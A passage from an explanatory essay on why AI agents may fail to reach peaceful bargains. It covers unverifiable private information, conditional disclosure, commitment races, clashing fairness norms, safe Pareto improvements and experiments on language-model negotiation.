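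Each agent would like to skew its report in its own favour. To discourage this, the agents go back to their default behaviour if their reports are too far apart to combine. The rule limits how much an agent can gain by lying, but it also prevents agreement between some honest agents whose estimates happen to be far apart. Some failures to agree therefore remain in equilibrium, for much the same reason that the honest procedure above needed a risk of war.

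Even a shared model doesn't ensure peace, because its equilibrium may include war, as in the table above at costs of 0.1. Clifton also notes that developers would have to coordinate on training their systems to use the procedure. His formal version assumes that they train on the same distribution of environments and that the systems encounter that distribution once deployed. This leaves developers, rather than the agents, to solve much of the problem of finding a common prior.

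### Proof of strength and secret weaknesses

The argument so far assumes that neither side can prove its claims. If a strong side can prove its strength, for instance by admitting inspectors, the problem may disappear. A strong side would disclose its strength to get better terms, so its opponent would infer that a silent side was weak. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail if disclosure is expensive or harmful to the side that discloses, or if the opponent isn't sure that the silent side had any proof to offer.

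Disclosure can also fail because the proof reveals too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose defences have a secret weak point that inspectors would discover while assessing its army. To illustrate this with the numbers in the table, suppose both sides know that A is strong, B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and war costs each side 0.1. A's best offer to B is only 0.1. A weak B accepts, but a strong B fights because war is worth 0.4 to it.

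A strong B could avoid the war by letting the inspectors in. A would then offer 0.4, just enough to stop B from fighting, but it would also attack the weak point. If that attack reduced B's payoff by 0.1, B would end up with 0.3, which is less than it expects from war, so it does better to keep its secret and fight.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, B discloses only if A has already committed to an agreed settlement and to not exploiting the weak point. Suppose A commits to give B 0.45 if the inspection shows that B is strong and 0.15 if it shows that B is weak. Either type of B then gets 0.05 more than it would otherwise, and A's expected payoff rises from 0.65 to 0.70. A weak B can't claim the larger share, because the inspectors would see that it was weak.

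They prove a general version of this result for agents that can make both their actions and their disclosures conditional on one another's commitments. These agents can reach any achievable outcome in equilibrium, provided it gives every type at least as much as that type could get if the other agents punished it for refusing to take part. An agent that does not make the required commitment learns nothing from the others, and they punish it. War can be avoided in this way however low its costs are.

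The theorem is consistent with Fey and Ramsay's because it drops one of their assumptions. In their model, a weak side can always pass itself off as strong, so a peaceful procedure has to give a side the same settlement whether it is weak or strong. Verified disclosure prevents this bluff, so the settlement can depend on each side's true odds of winning.

The other assumptions are demanding. The theorem assumes that no agent can fake a disclosure and that each can condition its behaviour on commitments it knows will bind the others. It also assumes that the agents share a prior and agree on what every combination of types and actions would lead to, so it does not address Clifton's worry about differing models. The theorem does not determine which of the many efficient equilibria the agents will choose.

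If B could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, ordinary unravelling would be enough and B would not need A's commitment. But *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which some information stays hidden even though the side that holds it can reveal as much or as little as it likes. A village has warriors hidden on a mountain, and they are stronger the higher they camp. Those camped low do better to leave the enemy guessing, because the enemy's paratroopers then tend to land farther from the village. With the costs used in the example, about 62 per cent of possible types stay silent, and all of those types end up at war.

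### Can AI agents verify what they are told?

DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how computer programs can carry out conditional disclosure. They extend Oesterheld's simulating program so that it checks whether the other program would disclose its information and keep to the agreed outcome. Like the original, it cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, which an opponent can exploit. If that probability is 1 per cent, the opponent can gain at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

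To do this, each agent would have to prove that the code it showed actually controlled its behaviour. Showing the code might also reveal information that the agent wanted to withhold until the other side had committed itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, so that an agent could show one without the other. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other and report only what both sides' commitments allowed, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

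Neural networks make this harder. The 2022 version of the paper notes that a network may have no cleanly separate modules, so an agent that shared its parameters could expose everything an opponent might exploit. The agent's commitments may also be spread through those parameters in a form that another developer's agent can't interpret. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different developers may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

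Better engineering might not remove every obstacle. Clifton and colleagues suggest that a very complex system's willingness to fight could depend on so many factors that an opponent could discover it only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power. The opponent would also have to check that the private information it received was real and not a convincing fake. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough to meet the theorem's conditions. They offer that level of transparency as an ideal for researchers to work towards.

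Some evidence suggests that training AI agents to pursue their own interests does not by itself make up for missing information. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues on negotiation under incomplete information. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, failed to reach agreement with humans more often than a model trained to imitate human negotiators. Both systems were simple by current standards, and neither could verify what its partner said. A closer test of the theory would give modern agents private information about their strength, vary the cost of conflict around Fey and Ramsay's threshold, and compare unverifiable messages with disclosure the other side can check.

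## Incompatible bargaining norms: when agents want different peaceful deals

Suppose A and B can bind themselves to any deal and hide nothing about their strength or costs. They still have to settle on one of the many deals that both prefer to war. A would again win a war with probability 0.6, but this time war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.3. War is therefore worth 0.5 to A and 0.1 to B, and both would do better than war under any deal that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.9.

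A may think it fair to split the 0.4 that peace saves evenly, which gives A a share of 0.7. B may think it fair to divide the stake by the odds of winning, which gives A 0.6. Either deal would leave both better off than war. But if A has committed to fight unless it gets 0.7, and B has committed to fight rather than concede more than 0.6, they go to war over a tenth of the stake. These are called incompatible commitments. Clifton and colleagues point out that better disclosure does not rule them out, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others will commit to.

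### Careful commitments

Clifton models this danger as a game of Chicken. Two agents want a prize worth 1. Each can bind itself to carry out a threat unless the other gives up the whole prize. With payoffs chosen for illustration, A's first, the game looks like this:

| | B does not threaten | B threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not threaten** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| **A threatens** | 1, 0 | −4.5, −4.5 |

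In two of the equilibria, one agent threatens and the other gives way. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each agent threatens with probability 0.1. Threatening is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45, and holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour. Both threaten in 1 per cent of games.

Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize. If both agents expect 0.45 from the original game, both would rather commit to any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 than play the original game. To choose among these splits they need a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one of the possible agreements. If both use the same rule, they commit to the same split and neither carries out its threat.

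The mixed equilibrium is a debatable benchmark, and Clifton says only that it may be reasonable. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) note in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each player in Chicken may expect the other to give way. If each agent in the example thinks the other will threaten only 2 per cent of the time, each expects 0.89 from threatening, and no split can give both that much. An agent could also feign such confidence to get better terms.

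The scheme also fails if the agents use different bargaining solutions or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. If A calculates that it should get 0.52 and B calculates that A should get 0.48, both carry out their threats and lose 4.5 over a difference of 0.04.

Clifton's more robust alternative is to commit to a bargaining procedure, such as alternating offers. One agent proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer. In the standard model, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, each round of delay shrinks the prize. If it shrinks by 10 per cent a round, the first proposer asks for about 53 per cent of it and the other agent accepts at once. A misjudged offer then leads to a round of delay instead of a war. The agents still have to commit to the same procedure and agree on who goes first.

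### Commitment races

A driver in the game of Chicken can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out the window before the other driver does. Clifton warns that AI agents, or the people overseeing them, may likewise rush to commit to their demands. Transparency could help, because an agent that watches its rival closely can notice a commitment in time to avoid making a conflicting one. But it could also worsen the race by making early commitments more attractive, since a commitment only puts pressure on a rival that can see it.

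*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. They could instead promise to back down if their demands clash, but a rival that knew of this promise would have a reason to demand more.

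*Boomerang*, a proposal posted online, would make every commitment provisional for a fixed period. Suppose Alice commits to driving on, and Bob, who has not yet seen her commitment, does the same a second later. Before the period ends, each secretly decides whether to withdraw. Only Bob, who committed second, may make his decision depend on Alice's, so he can withdraw if she does not. A critic objected that Alice would rather bind herself irrevocably elsewhere. *Boomerang* acknowledges that the hardest part would be getting everyone to use the same system.

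### Why fair rules disagree

Agents that avoid a race can still disagree about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game that has two possible agreements. One is worth 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and the other is worth 2 to each. If the players aim for different agreements, both get nothing.

Each of the common bargaining solutions corresponds to a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes from the players' payoffs. They recommend different agreements:

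| Rule | What it looks for | Choice | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The highest total | First agreement | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | The most for the worse-off player | Second agreement | 2, 2 |
| Nash | The highest product of the players' gains | A fair coin between the two | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The same fraction of each player's best possible gain | A fair coin between the two | 3, 1.5 |

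Economists compare such rules by their axioms, the general properties each rule satisfies. All four rules produce efficient outcomes and treat the players impartially, but none has every other property that seems desirable.

One such property is that the choice should not depend on the units. If player 2's payoffs are measured in units a quarter of the size, the agreements become (4, 4) and (2, 8), although nothing real has changed. The utilitarian rule now selects the second agreement and the egalitarian rule selects the first. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still select the coin toss.

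Removing an option that a rule did not choose should not change the rule's choice either. Suppose player 1 can no longer get more than 3. The Nash rule still selects the coin toss, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves to about (2.57, 1.71) because player 1's best possible payoff has fallen. Like the Nash rule, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy this condition.

It also seems reasonable that nobody should lose when there is more to share. If the first agreement were worth only 2.5 to player 1, the utilitarian rule would select the second. Raising that value to 4 makes the rule select the first instead, which cuts player 2's payoff from 2 to 1. The Nash rule can also leave a player worse off in this way, but the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules never do.

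The choice of rule matters less in symmetric games. If the agreements were worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial rule would recommend a fair coin toss between them. Impartial rules can also exclude unreasonable demands. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, the agreements are worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), and no impartial rule would prefer the second. They are concerned with normative disagreement, in which agents follow different defensible norms and so aim at different agreements. They define a bargaining norm as covering which agreement to seek, what counts as a deviation from it, and how to respond to a deviation.

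### Agents trained on different norms

Stastny and colleagues tested this in 2021 on four games, using small reinforcement-learning agents much simpler than today's language models. Two of the games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, had a single obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, players on a grid gain by taking each other's coins but do better overall if both leave them alone. The other two games were asymmetric bargaining problems. One was a repeated version of the game with agreements worth (4, 1) and (2, 2). The other was a Coin Game in which the players earn the highest total by always collecting a shared coin together, but one of them benefits more from it.

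Some agents used LOLA, a method that accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects what its opponent learns. Others used a form of tit-for-tat that maximises a chosen welfare function and punishes a partner that deviates. The welfare function was either utilitarian or inequity-averse, with the latter subtracting a penalty for unequal rewards. The experimenters compared self-play, where agents meet their training partners, to cross-play, where they meet agents from separate training runs.

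In the first two games, agents usually cooperated in cross-play as well. In the bargaining problems, cooperation fell slightly in cross-play when both agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. In the asymmetric Coin Game, a score of 0 meant complete failure and 1 meant the best possible result under one of the two welfare functions. Pairs of utilitarian tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 and inequity-averse pairs scored 0.95, but mixed pairs scored only 0.12.

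When those two agents swapped roles, however, they scored 0.92, so different norms do not always clash. They probably clash only when the player who gains less from the shared coin wants compensation and the other sees no reason to give it. Some tit-for-tat agents mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for defection and punished it.

The LOLA agents had no explicit welfare function. In the repeated game, separate training runs settled on different agreements, and agents from runs with different agreements failed to cooperate when paired. In the asymmetric Coin Game, most runs learned similar, fairly egalitarian behaviour, so different norms caused little extra failure.

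To address this, the experimenters built norm-adaptive agents, each of which accepts a set of welfare functions, or norms. If such an agent sees its partner following another norm in the set, it picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that none of its norms allows. In the repeated game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no norm in common. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the pairing of an inequity-averse agent with a utilitarian one had scored 0.12. It scored 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent was made adaptive and 0.91 when the utilitarian agent was.

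This flexibility makes an agent exploitable. If player 1 will accept either agreement and player 2 accepts only (2, 2), player 1 ends up with 2 instead of 4. Each player therefore does best to be stubborn if the other is flexible, but both get nothing if both are stubborn. Developers choosing between flexible and stubborn agents are thus playing another game of Chicken.

Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose player 1 follows a strategy designed for the (4, 1) agreement and player 2 follows one designed for (2, 2). Player 1 can't get more than 2 from this mismatch. If it could, it would gain by deviating from the (2, 2) agreement, so that agreement wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't get more than 1. An agent that does better than this against partners with other norms must be exploitable.

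### Ways to limit the damage

Clifton and colleagues suggest a hierarchy of commitments. If the agents' first demands clash, they move to a second bargaining process, then to a third if they still clash, and so on. In the opening example, A and B could agree in advance to split any difference between their demands, which would give A 0.65. But each would then gain by exaggerating its first demand, and they might also disagree about which second process is fair.

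Another idea, from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to accept unfair offers some of the time, but rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. B could accept A's demand for 0.7 slightly less than half the time and otherwise fight. Demanding 0.7 would then get A just under 0.6 on average, so A would do better to ask for the 0.6 that B considers fair. If A still demands 0.7, the chance of war is a little over half instead of 100%.

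In the comments on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, a critic argued that sufficiently smart agents would solve the problem with policies of this kind. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the agenda, replied that such a policy deters only agents that know about it. Another agent may already have committed itself because it expected a different policy.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. It reduces the harm from failing to agree, even if the agents disagree about what is fair. The simulated war described earlier can be a safe Pareto improvement if the agents make the same demands they would have made without it and use it only when those demands clash.

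Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. If both send armies to claim it, they fight a devastating war. The two parliaments can instead order their representatives to send no army, but to treat conflicting demands as if they led to war. Each order applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. The representatives face the same choices as before, so they should make the same demands, but conflicting demands no longer do any harm.

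With the payoffs from the game of Chicken, representatives who play the mixed equilibrium would still clash 1 per cent of the time. If a clash is really worth 0 to each country instead of −4.5, each country's average payoff rises from 0.45 to 0.495. The countries can see that they gain without knowing how often their representatives would clash. But the representatives must still treat a clash as if it were war. If they acted on its true payoff, threatening would never leave them worse off, so both might threaten every time and get nothing.

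An agent can apply the same idea to threats by adopting a surrogate goal, which means treating threats against something it does not really value as seriously as threats against what it does value. If a threat against the surrogate fails, carrying it out does no real damage. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes experiments that use prompting and fine-tuning to produce this behaviour in language models.

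Sauerberg and Oesterheld change the real payoffs instead. In their version of Chicken, a crash is worth −9 to each player and mutual swerving 3 to each. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The players agree to lotteries and side payments that move every payoff halfway towards 5. A crash is then worth −2 and mutual swerving 4, and a lone swerver gets 3 while the other still gets 5. The incentives keep the same structure, so the players should behave as before, and neither can end up worse off. The extra value comes from an option the players would not normally use, which has a higher total payoff than any of the usual outcomes.

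There may be several safe Pareto improvements, and agents can disagree about which to use. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. If the programs' usual demands clash, each lists the fallback outcomes it would accept, and they choose one on both lists. Each program can safely list outcomes that are no better for its opponent than if the opponent gave in completely, because these give the opponent no reason to be more aggressive. If both do so, each gets at least as much as it would from the efficient agreement that is worst for it.

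In the game with agreements worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), this guarantees 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, which matches Stastny and colleagues' upper limit for mismatched strategies. The programs can therefore reach that limit instead of getting nothing, but the result is still worse than either agreement.

The main objection is that a safety net may encourage agents to demand more. Without one, player 1 risks getting nothing by insisting on 4. With one, it gets 2 if player 2 also insists, which is no less than it would get by giving in. Player 2 is in the same position, so both may always insist and end up with (2, 1), even if they would otherwise have reached an agreement.

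DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents do not expect their opponents to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it an open question whether this assumption holds, and says the 2024 algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. One remedy is to offer the fallback only to opponents whose demands are no higher than they would have been without it, but this requires an agent to verify what its opponent would otherwise have demanded. The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it worries that hasty commitments by early systems or their developers could rule them out.

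### How language models bargain

Recent experiments with language models have found many missed agreements, but have mostly traced them to causes other than differing standards of fairness. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each instructed to do the best for its own group. One requested a plan, another chose which plan to propose, and all three had to approve it. Only 6 of 60 games ended in an agreement that benefited everyone. When the proposer could see how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 of 60 did.

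Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them about half the time. The voters approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and representatives rejected every offer that would have reduced their group's points. The proposer's offers therefore caused the missed agreements, and there is no sign that the voters held out for a fairer share.

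A shared idea of fairness can also lead to poor deals. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models negotiated over resources for projects with different needs. Both asked for equal amounts in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and almost half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. The models settled for an even split without finding out what each needed. This accounts for only a small part of the failures. Most occurred in the first round, before the models had any shared history, or in later rounds when the models changed an allocation without finding the best one.

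In a negotiation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), one GPT-5.1 agent challenges another's claim about fairness. But some of the paper's other examples involve misleading claims, such as a false statement about costs, and are closer to the problem of private information.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found different norms among people and AI agents. People trading coloured chips tended to offer one chip for each chip they requested, while agents based on GPT-4o usually offered more than they asked for. Other language models readily accepted these generous offers, and some GPT-4o agents gained about as much as the human players. It is unclear whether people would keep to their one-for-one norm when bargaining with AI agents that do not share it.
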